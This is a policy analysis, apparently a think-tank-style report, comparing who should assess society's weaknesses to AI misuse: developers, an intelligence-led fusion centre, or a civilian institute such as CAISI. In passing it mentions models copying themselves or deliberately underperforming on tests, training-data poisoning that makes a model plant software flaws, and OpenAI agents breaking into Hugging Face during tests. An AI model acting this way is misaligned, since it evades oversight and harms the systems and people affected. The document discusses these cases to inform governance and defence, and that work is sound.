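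The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also keeps a separate research list of dangers it does not yet understand well enough to track, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests.

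The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows much the same steps. The company identifies the main routes to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Unlike OpenAI, it also sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Anthropic rebuilt its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, which explain how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together.

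All three are forms of threat analysis. None of them requires the company to look for weaknesses in society that several threats share, and OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude such weaknesses. Talking a clerk into resetting a password is an old trick, so it would probably fail the novelty test. The severity test applies to one danger at a time. If a weakness led to $80 billion of damage from each of fraud, sabotage and espionage, the total would reach the scale of severe harm, but none of the three would reach it alone.

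OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also omits persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead deals with it partly through its rules for how models should behave and partly by investigating misuse. Legal duties seem to have widened the coverage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices match new laws, includes harmful manipulation among its risk areas.

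The thresholds also rest on an assumption about how well protected the victim is. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as critical because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small water utility may not be well protected, and an attacker may not need an unknown flaw to get into it, so a model well below the threshold could still be a serious danger to it. To set a second threshold for weaker targets, OpenAI would have to find out how weak they are.

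A company can also change its framework or the team behind it. Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. A hospital that relied on the team's findings would have no say in such decisions.

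### Misuse investigators and the Frontier Model Forum

Developers also employ investigators who look for misuse of released models. They can start from a suspicious account, link it to others that behave the same way, and close them all. Some companies pool what they each see of an attacker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Microsoft, which works with OpenAI to monitor attacks.

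These investigators know more about attempts than about results. They may see that someone asked for a script for ringing a help desk, but not whether the help desk then reset the password. The result matters most to a vulnerability analyst, and the targeted bank or utility has that information, if anyone has noticed the break-in.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March that year, it announced that they had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are mainly flaws in AI models and their safeguards. A member might learn that a particular wording gets round a rival's safety limits and check its own model for the same flaw. It would be less likely to learn about weaknesses outside AI systems, such as hospital pharmacies accepting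 forged prescriptions.

CSET suggests that the forum could also be a single point of contact for national security agencies. Officials would then not have to approach each member separately, though they would still need to approach companies outside the forum. Nvidia and xAI, for example, signed the White House Accord but were not among the forum's members in 2025. Any such arrangement is harder to apply to models that anyone can download and run, because the developer has no log to share once a criminal runs the model on his own computer.

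### What the law and the Accord require

Laws now partly determine what developers assess and report. California and the European Union have the most detailed requirements in force. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also legislated on risk assessment and incident reporting.

| Source of the duty | Risks that the developer assesses | Incidents that it reports |
|---|---|---|
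| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, on similar lines | To the state within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other large-scale risks that the company identifies | To the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
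| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; models that enter systems in unintended ways | None to the government; teams and auditors report to a committee of the board |

The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI (2026) ties its governance framework to both the code and California's law.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only cases in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It excludes a fraud in which the fraudster uses a model to prepare a telephone call, because the fraudster remains in charge. The harm must also come from a single incident. A thousand thefts of $2 million through the same weakness would cost $2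 billion, but unless they were treated as one incident, each would be far below the limit.

Under the law, however, one office receives reports from several developers and may pass them on to other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised summary each year. An official could notice that two companies had described the same kind of failure, but would have to ask hospitals and utilities whether they share a weakness that makes the failure worse.

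The EU code comes closest to requiring vulnerability analysis. Under it, companies looking for sources of risk consider the balance between attack and defence and the vulnerability of the people a model is likely to harm. But each company does this only for its own model, so several may study the same hospital procedure separately, or each may assume someone else has studied it.

The White House Accord is mainly about whether a company's safeguards work. It has four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems. Under the schedule CNA reported in December 2026, the companies have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies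 "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

The Accord creates no penalties and no supervising agency, and its text does not specify what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish companies for breaking public promises, according to a suggestion cited in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The institute, which generally favours limited government, also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors, because this avoids government licensing. For cross-cutting vulnerabilities, what the auditor checks matters more than whether the auditor is independent. An auditor who checks whether the controls operate as intended could approve them all without checking whether they cover fraud against a bank.

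### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest evidence on what specialists think of this division of labour. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

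The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to weapons. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each rating came from 34 to 163 experts. They scored the responsibility of seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public who might suffer the harm scored only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts rated them and AI users the most vulnerable.

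The experts also estimated how bad each risk could become by 2030. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the worst of which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments added no further protection, and then assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. With no further protection, the average estimate for the worst level was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical efforts, it remained above 10% for five.

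| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with practical efforts |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

These figures are averages of opinion and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The researchers described practical efforts in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. The list of remaining risks is still informative because a developer can do little about several of them, since a safety team can't decide, for example, how a country shares the gains from automation.

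The responsibility scores give only limited support to the view that developers should do the analysis. Experts gave a single score for responsibility, which the survey defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 because they help to cause the harm, even if someone else would be better at analysing it. The question was also about addressing each risk, which includes fixing it, and the study did not cover which measures would work. Governance actors scored as highly as developers, so the scores give no reason to choose one over the other. The survey also put sector agencies, intelligence centres and technical institutes in the same group, so its scores cannot distinguish between them.

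Saeri and colleagues themselves conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. A company that slows down to make its model safer bears the loss, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They also fear that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could weaken together, because competition gives companies a reason to press governments for looser rules.

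The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and placed information, finance and national security highest overall. This is a rare attempt to compare sectors on a common scale, but readers cannot tell from two sectors' high scores whether they share a weakness. Finance scored highly for fraud, for instance, and health care for loss of privacy. Weak identity checks might contribute to both problems, or the causes might be unrelated.

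### What a developer cannot see or repair

A company sees only how people use its own models. A careful attacker could ask one company's model to translate an email, another's to explain a controller's manual and a third's to write a short program. Each request might look innocent to the company that received it. Pooled reporting helps if at least one company becomes suspicious and the others can search for the same person, but it works less well if nobody notices anything odd. Competing companies will also have to consider antitrust law before sharing much about their customers.

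A self-regulatory body could help developers pool incident reports more regularly. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may allow the industry to set one up for safety and security standards. Such a body could require its members to describe incidents in the same terms. Unless banks and utilities took part, its reports would still mostly describe what people asked the models to do.

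Developers also lack classified intelligence. They may know that an account holder is asking about power stations, but not that an intelligence agency has been following the same person for a year. Government testing can partly address this. CSET describes how the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers, so specialists can judge a model's answers without teaching the company how to build a bomb. The same arrangement would suit other tests based on secret data. It is less useful for learning what an adversary intends, because sharing some intelligence would reveal its source.

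Developers have reasons not to publish what they find. CSET expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate to disclose incidents that could damage their reputations. A developer has even less to gain from announcing that its model is good at exploiting a weakness in hospitals, because this may alarm customers and attract attackers. Some companies disclosed incidents late in 2026, and the government is now setting up its own reporting system.

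Audits meet part of this objection, because they make it harder for a company to hide what it has found. According to MeriTalk, Kupor said the government would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to check the results and take enforcement action. How strong such checks are depends on who can require them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power and health care, to compare ways of making developers protect their models from theft and misuse. They rated self-regulation low on both security and likelihood of compliance, industry-run certification medium-low on both, and government-enforced standards high on both, though at the greatest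 cost to companies. They were studying the security of developers' own models, but a company has even less reason to look hard for weaknesses outside its own business.

Liability changes developers' incentives more directly. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5 units and averts 4 units of loss in each of three fields, or 12 in total. A developer that pays for none of the losses has no financial reason to build it. If courts made the developer pay half of the losses, the safeguard would save it 6 units and be worth building. If they made it pay a third, the safeguard would save it only 4 units, and paying the damages would be cheaper. In practice, developers will often pay only a small share, because a victim has to discover that an AI model was involved and show which one.

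Even a developer with perfect incentives cannot repair a water utility. If its testers find that a model can take over an old type of pump controller, the developer can warn the manufacturer and train the model to refuse. Both steps help, but an attacker may switch to another company's model, whereas replacing the controller would prevent the attack whichever model was used. To decide whether the replacement is worth its price, someone has to know how many utilities still use that controller, whether their staff can run the pumps by hand, and which hospitals would lose water first. A developer has no right to demand this information, and a utility would have good reason not to give it to a company that sells AI.

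## The view that an intelligence-led centre should do it

A government agency could at least ask the utility about its controllers. An intelligence agency might also know something that neither the utility nor the developer knows, such as whether a foreign service has been studying that type of controller. Some researchers therefore want to give the work to a fusion centre, a standing body that combines information from several organisations into shared assessments. Its main contributors would be intelligence agencies and AI companies.

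### Why secret and company information belong together

Evidence of a planned attack may be split among several organisations, none of which sees much wrong with its own part. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile government has asked a laboratory to study a certain pathogen, while an AI developer notices that several accounts have asked its model about the same organism. Laboratories often study pathogens for ordinary reasons, and the accounts could belong to students, so neither observation justifies much action on its own.

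A hypothetical example shows what combining a developer's data with intelligence could add. A developer's filters flag 2,000 accounts a year for worrying questions about biology, and two of them belong to people who mean harm. An investigator who opens one account at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding either. If intelligence agencies can narrow the list to 20 accounts that still include both, the chance rises to one in ten. The developer probably couldn't narrow the list this far by reading the questions more closely, because a student and a would-be poisoner may ask much the same things.

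Intelligence on which groups are attempting an attack, and how far they have got, could also give officials some basis for estimating how likely it is, which is part of what the sector agencies' 2024 assessments lacked. A developer that knew which step had held up a real weapons programme could test whether its model helps with that step, instead of guessing which steps matter.

The main argument for a standing body is that clearing staff, building secure rooms and settling legal agreements takes months, so officials and companies cannot leave this work until a crisis arrives. In June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days over a disputed flaw in their safeguards, the two sides had no shared account of the facts.

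Specialists broadly favour better channels for sharing information. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank possible work on AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though their disclosure does not list this item among those from which they might profit. The ranking supports sharing between laboratories, industry and government, but does not settle whether an intelligence agency should coordinate it.

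### Hersman's centre and two alternatives

Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) offers the most detailed design. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction. Her AI Threat Fusion Center would exchange classified intelligence and sensitive company data every day and use both to write risk assessments. It would run classified tests of frontier models and give companies a single established channel for reporting users who seem dangerous. It would also advise on information hazards, meaning data that could help an attacker if published, and pass on warning signs in a crisis.

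Hersman expects clearing company employees to remain slow, and the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens. She would therefore rely on a core of cleared experts and, when necessary, give other people a one-time briefing on a single sensitive matter. Everyone else would receive documents written at a lower classification. A "tear line" in such a document separates what outsiders may read from details that would reveal how an agency got the information. For example, the secret part might describe an intercepted call that named a laboratory, while the rest might mention only a growing interest in a type of organism.

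She adds several limits to make companies willing to take part. A firewall would stop officials from using what companies share for punitive regulatory or police action, and a safe harbour would reduce companies' liability when they share in good faith. Companies would send suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do, but no identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce domestic law. Companies and officials would jointly govern, fund and staff it.

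The centre would begin with biology, where companies have no established channel for discussing attacks with the government. Biological attacks are rare and much of the evidence about them is highly sensitive, whereas cyber attacks are common and companies have long had ways to warn one another about them. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measures knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

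She suggested that officials include the centre in the partnerships with AI companies that the June memorandum required them to form by 3 October. Officials do not have to publish anything about those partnerships, so it is unclear whether they adopted any of the plan.

*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes building on an existing office instead. The White House would designate ODNI as the federal office for combining information about AI risk. ODNI would contribute classified intelligence on threats, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in 2026), would contribute what it learns from companies' reports and outside evaluations. ODNI would then send findings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks, through separate channels for different clearance levels. The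 memo also calls for warning indicators tied to planned responses and a reserve of vetted experts the government could call up.

Under this plan, companies would deal mainly with a civilian agency that cannot prosecute them, which might make them more candid. But every report would have to pass from CAISI to ODNI before anyone compared it with intelligence. CAISI also has no basis in statute, and the memo recommends that Congress provide one, along with at least $84 million a year.

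A more modest proposal is to create an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, for AI. Other industries already have these organisations, through which companies in one sector warn one another about threats. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to establish one for AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official still reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch appears to have followed.

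Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want Homeland Security to set up this AI-ISAC as a two-way exchange of threat intelligence between developers and national security agencies. They worry mainly that an adversary will secretly alter a model, for example by planting text in its training data, so that it puts flaws into the software it writes. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, favours using existing centres instead of creating a new one, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Companies can also report AI-related cyber incidents to the government through a voluntary process set out in a CISA playbook (2025).

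| | AI Threat Fusion Center | ODNI as fusion point | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Undecided | ODNI, working with CAISI | An organisation set up through Homeland Security |
| Inputs | Classified intelligence; companies' reports of suspicious patterns, risky prompts and model capabilities | Classified intelligence from ODNI; industry reports and outside evaluations from CAISI | Threat intelligence from developers and national security agencies |
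| Outputs | Risk assessments, classified model tests, advice on information hazards, crisis warnings | Threat information for CISA, other defenders, agencies' chief AI officers and industry | Threat information for developers and agencies |
| Powers | None over companies; a safe harbour as an incentive | None over companies | None over companies |
| Scope | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with biology first | National security risks from AI, with much of the detail on cyber security | Threats to the security of AI systems |

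### One report on its way to a health agency

Hersman's design would need many things to go right, as one example shows. Suppose a user of a commercial model asks a series of questions that together look like an attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous. Under this design, a report about those questions might travel as follows.

1. The company's filter flags the account, and a specialist decides whether it looks like ordinary research. If the specialist is not a US citizen, she has probably never seen the intelligence on how real weapons programmes behave.
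2. The company's lawyers decide what to send. Export-control law may restrict the model's answers, and the lawyers can point to no statute that clearly protects the company if it shares them. They remove the user's name.
3. Analysts at the centre compare the pattern with classified intelligence. Without a name they can match subjects and methods, but to identify the person someone would have to go back to the company, probably with a court order.
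4. The centre asks other developers whether they have seen anything similar. The developers compete with one another, so their lawyers raise antitrust law.
5. The analysts conclude that the pattern resembles a foreign programme and draft a version for the health agency. Whoever supplied the key intelligence wants to check that the draft does not expose a source.
6. The health agency turns the notice into a request to hospitals and state laboratories, perhaps to report certain unusual samples faster. It cannot tell them why, and a busy laboratory director may treat the request as routine.

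If a report had a 90% chance of getting through each of the six steps, only about 53% of reports would get through all six. A standing body improves the odds by settling the rules in advance, which is a fair argument for having one, but the later steps would still depend on people outside it.

The firewall causes another difficulty if the user is planning an attack, because somebody must then tell the police. Hersman's wording would prevent officials from using shared data for punitive regulatory or law enforcement action. If that protects only the companies, the police could still pursue the user, but if it also protects users, analysts could discover a plot and be unable to give the evidence to a prosecutor. A statute would have to settle this, probably with an exception for danger to life.

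### The law on sharing

Export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict information that could help someone build a weapon. When a model reveals such information, its answer is the most useful part of the company's report and also the part the law is most likely to control. Hersman warns that companies can face civil penalties and criminal liability for transmitting controlled findings, so it is safer for them to say nothing. She thinks companies may need relief from Congress, although a centre with a clear mandate could help by establishing who may receive the findings.

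The antitrust problem looks easier to solve. Regulators worry when competitors pool information, because a meeting about dangerous users could turn into one about prices or release dates. But in 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued a policy statement that Hersman treats as a precedent for well-designed sharing. She proposes that companies send anonymised data to the centre, which would combine it, rather than to one another.

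No contract can fix the shortage of cleared staff. The engineer who adjusts a model's biological filter may be a foreign national and therefore ineligible for clearance. A cleared colleague could tell her to block a certain kind of question but not explain why, so she would have trouble judging which variations are also dangerous. One-time briefings would not help if they were also open only to citizens. Companies could move cleared people into such jobs, but few people know both how to tune a filter and what a weapons programme needs.

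Hersman's model for a safe harbour is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. It also exempts what they share from freedom of information requests and preserves their legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

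Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods over the past year. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). Congress then extended it to 30 September and again to 11 December 2026. A section of the House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add definitions for AI, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that section (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

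Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

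The outcome was still undecided in early December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a bill to fund the government past 11 December, to which he hoped to attach the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators had not yet released a text. Either part could include an extension, since earlier extensions passed as part of funding bills.

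A lapse might do less damage than industry suggests. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing during the year of uncertainty. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. An AI developer deciding whether to join a new centre would be in the same position as those organisations.

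Even a ten-year renewal would do little to protect the report in the example, because the Act covers indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures against them, not a user's questions about a pathogen. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI security needs, and would like an update for attacks such as distillation, but he was speaking about cyber security. Congress would have to write a separate safe harbour for biology, and would probably meet the same objections.

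The administration's record on legal protection is mixed. Homeland Security has revived a council in which infrastructure companies discuss threats with officials, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits its predecessor's liability protections. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November 2026 members of the Super Intelligence Force discussed options for letting infrastructure companies report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

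### Distrust, privacy and secrecy

Hersman concedes that trust between AI companies and the government is low, and says officials' handling of the Anthropic dispute seemed punitive and arbitrary. Her firewall is meant to address this, but if it exists only as policy, it will last only as long as officials choose to respect it. If ODNI hosted the centre, Jay Clayton would oversee it while also chairing the Super Intelligence Force, whose vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Companies would have to trust him not to use information from one job in the other. A firewall in statute, with penalties for breaching it, would be more convincing.

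Companies also have to consider how a later administration might treat their contact with intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its 2025 reorganisation says that its Foreign Malign Influence Center had a relationship with social media companies for several years. It alleges that the relationship may have served to turn intelligence against Americans, and mentions contact with Twitter, Google and Facebook over a newspaper story in 2020. This is the administration's account of its predecessors but, like Paul's amendment, it shows that contact between intelligence officials and technology companies can lead to political accusations years later. An AI developer that reported its users to a fusion centre would take a similar risk.

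Shared governance may reassure companies, but it creates a conflict of interest. Companies with seats on the board could discourage an assessment that made their own models look dangerous. Hersman's outline gives no seats to hospitals and utilities, which would suffer much of the harm.

The safeguards for users also reduce what the centre can achieve. In the earlier example, intelligence narrowed 2,000 flagged accounts to 20. Matching the accounts by name would require the company to give an intelligence body all 2,000 names, 1,998 of which belong to people who intend no harm. The agencies could instead give the company their list of suspects, but that would reveal whom they are watching. Hersman keeps identifiable logs out of the centre, so her analysts would compare patterns of behaviour, which would narrow the list less. Cryptographic methods that compare two lists and reveal only the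 names on both might recover some of the benefit. But both sides would need reliable names, and people planning an attack rarely register under their real ones.

Still, there is a privacy argument for the centre. If investigators have to look into accounts anyway, they should examine 20 that they have good reason to suspect rather than 2,000 chosen without good reason. The strength of this argument depends on whether the centre keeps to the purpose Congress gave it. Hersman would copy the legal protections for Americans' information at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI.

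Secrecy has drawbacks even when everyone behaves well. CSET accepts that the government might want to be vague about new AI capabilities while it prepares a response. But it argues that publishing even fairly sensitive findings lets people outside government respond, and that too much secrecy could breed mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. A classified assessment is also hard to correct, because outside specialists who could spot mistakes cannot read it.

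Some companies would rather leave the government out. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that more than 120 technology organisations had proposed a confidential exchange of AI security incidents and near misses. No single vendor would control the exchange's findings, and affected organisations would be notified promptly. The plan avoids most of the clearance problems, but the exchange would lack classified intelligence, so it cannot replace Hersman's centre where biology is concerned.

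### What is left at ODNI

Rosen and Covino call ODNI the natural hub for classified threat intelligence. In 2025, however, ODNI reduced the two centres best suited to the work. Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0 that cut back the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center as redundant. According to the reorganisation's fact sheet, action on global health issues "falls well outside of ODNI's core mission". ODNI put the savings at about $29 million a year for the biosecurity centre and $10 million for the cyber centre.

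The core functions of both centres were due to move to other parts of ODNI, including the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. The council then lost much of its capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts by July, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. The CIA, once the main author of the council's assessments, stopped co-writing them in 2025, according to *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The CIA replied that it participates fully in the council's process, and an ODNI official said output was close to its historical trend.

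ODNI had about 2,000 employees in February 2025 and planned to keep 1,300, according to CBS News. By July 2026 it had little more than half that original 2,000. Rosen and Covino wrote in May, before the last round of cuts. The National Counterterrorism Center largely escaped the cuts, so the buildings, computers and legal rules that Hersman wants to copy still exist. But in late 2025 the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the centre for several weeks because it thought the centre had exceeded its authority.

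Clayton has begun to reverse some of this. In November he was asking some dismissed employees to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which relays an NBC News report. If ODNI's figures are right, restoring what it cut from both centres would cost about $39 million a year, less than half of what Rosen and Covino want for CAISI. Rehiring is a bigger obstacle than money, because specialists in biological weapons who have found other jobs may not want to return to an office that called their work redundant.

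The NSA plans an AI mission centre that should be fully operational in January 2027, and the CIA has a new office that acts as a single point of contact for companies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. But both agencies collect foreign intelligence, and Hersman wants the intelligence-led centre kept separate from intelligence collection. Companies with customers abroad might also hesitate to send user reports to the NSA.

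The agencies that would receive the centre's findings are also short of resources. Daniel says that because of lower staffing and budgets, CISA now issues fewer alerts and the government's standards institute adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it lists.

### Weaknesses that no enemy has targeted

All three proposals are mainly for threat analysis. The analysts would work from intelligence on hostile actors and companies' records of suspicious behaviour, so they would learn of a weakness once somebody had shown an interest in it. That is often a sensible way to set priorities, because a country has far more weaknesses than it can repair, and evidence that an enemy is looking at one of them is a good reason to repair that one first.

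The method fails when analysts treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The gang in the earlier example had a one-in-ten chance of attacking and posed an expected loss of 5 units a year. Nobody has yet shown an interest in a weakness at laboratory suppliers, so the chance of an attempt there might be only one in fifty. If an attempt would succeed half the time and cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units. An analyst who works from intelligence reports will notice the gang but may never examine the suppliers. To rank the two risks correctly, somebody has to study the suppliers' procedures and the consequences of a release before there is any enemy to report on.

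Accidents fit even less well into an intelligence-led centre's work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while the American company was running its own tests. Intelligence on foreign governments would not have revealed this, although the centre might have learned of it afterwards through a route for companies to report high-risk behaviour.

Parts of the proposals come closer to vulnerability analysis. When testing a model or judging whether to release a dataset, Hersman's centre would assess what an attacker could do, whether or not one existed. Rosen and Covino want the Energy Department's national laboratories to help infrastructure operators find and repair flaws in their control systems, but they list this separately from the fusion point. The Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, also starts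 from the weakness and does not need to know who might attack.

Congress could widen a fusion centre's mandate to include domestic weaknesses. The centre would then need hospital managers, water engineers and people who understand how laboratory suppliers check their customers, most of whom would have to wait for security clearances. Hospitals, water utilities and laboratory suppliers would also have to describe their failings to a body built around the intelligence agencies, and trust the firewall as much as the AI companies do.

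One good reason to involve such a body is that it could protect a combined list of the country's unrepaired weaknesses. The list would be extremely useful to an attacker, and intelligence agencies have experience in protecting documents of that kind. They could hold the full list while sector agencies released single entries to the people able to fix them. A manager who has to change a hospital's procedure for resetting passwords would need only one entry, but she would need to see all of it, including what the weakness is and how an attacker would use it.

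## The view that a civilian technical institute should do it

A civilian institute could write the entry on password resets and send it to the hospital manager without first getting her a security clearance. Supporters of this view want the analysts to be engineers and scientists who can test AI models, publish most of their findings and talk to developers they have no power to punish. The United States already has a small body of this kind, CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department. The United Kingdom has a larger one, the AI Security Institute.

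### Measuring a weakness before anyone attacks it

People who know how to test an AI model can also use it to test an organisation's defences. Suppose an institute's staff get permission from several hospitals to have a model ring their help desks 200 times, posing as an employee who needs a new password. The model succeeds in 30% of the calls. The hospitals then begin ringing employees back on a known number. When the staff repeat the 200 calls, the model succeeds in 5% of them.

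The numbers are invented, but such an experiment would measure vulnerability directly, as an attempt's chance of success. A hospital that expects two attempts a year, each costing $1 million if it succeeds, could work out that ringing back cuts its expected annual loss from $600,000 to $100,000. A bank with a similar help desk could combine the same success rates with its own figures for attempts and losses.

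Few officials could run the experiment well. Rosen and Covino observe that the federal government's technical expertise on frontier AI is concentrated at CAISI. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on making models do what their designers intend.

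A civilian body can also share its findings with the people who have to fix the vulnerabilities. Publishing them reaches organisations that a distribution list might miss, such as small clinics. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, quotes analysts who doubted that CAISI would keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies took more control.

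Companies have also been willing to work with testers who cannot fine or prosecute them. By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal also reported that OpenAI and other companies had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. This suggests that companies find CAISI useful, though they might also prefer an examiner that can't block their releases.

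### Two designs for a stronger CAISI

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, proposed in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) that CAISI should lead the rest of the government on AI risks. CNAS sees the underlying difficulty as that the government has the duty to protect national security while companies have most of the technical knowledge. Under the proposal, CAISI would become the government's main centre for testing models and receive more information from developers. The White House science office would work with it on a plan to make testing and information sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fail.

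The science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would jointly lead a working group on AI and national security, so CAISI would not direct other departments by itself. The group would prepare plans for particular emergencies and report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants regular exercises with companies and a procedure for learning from incidents.

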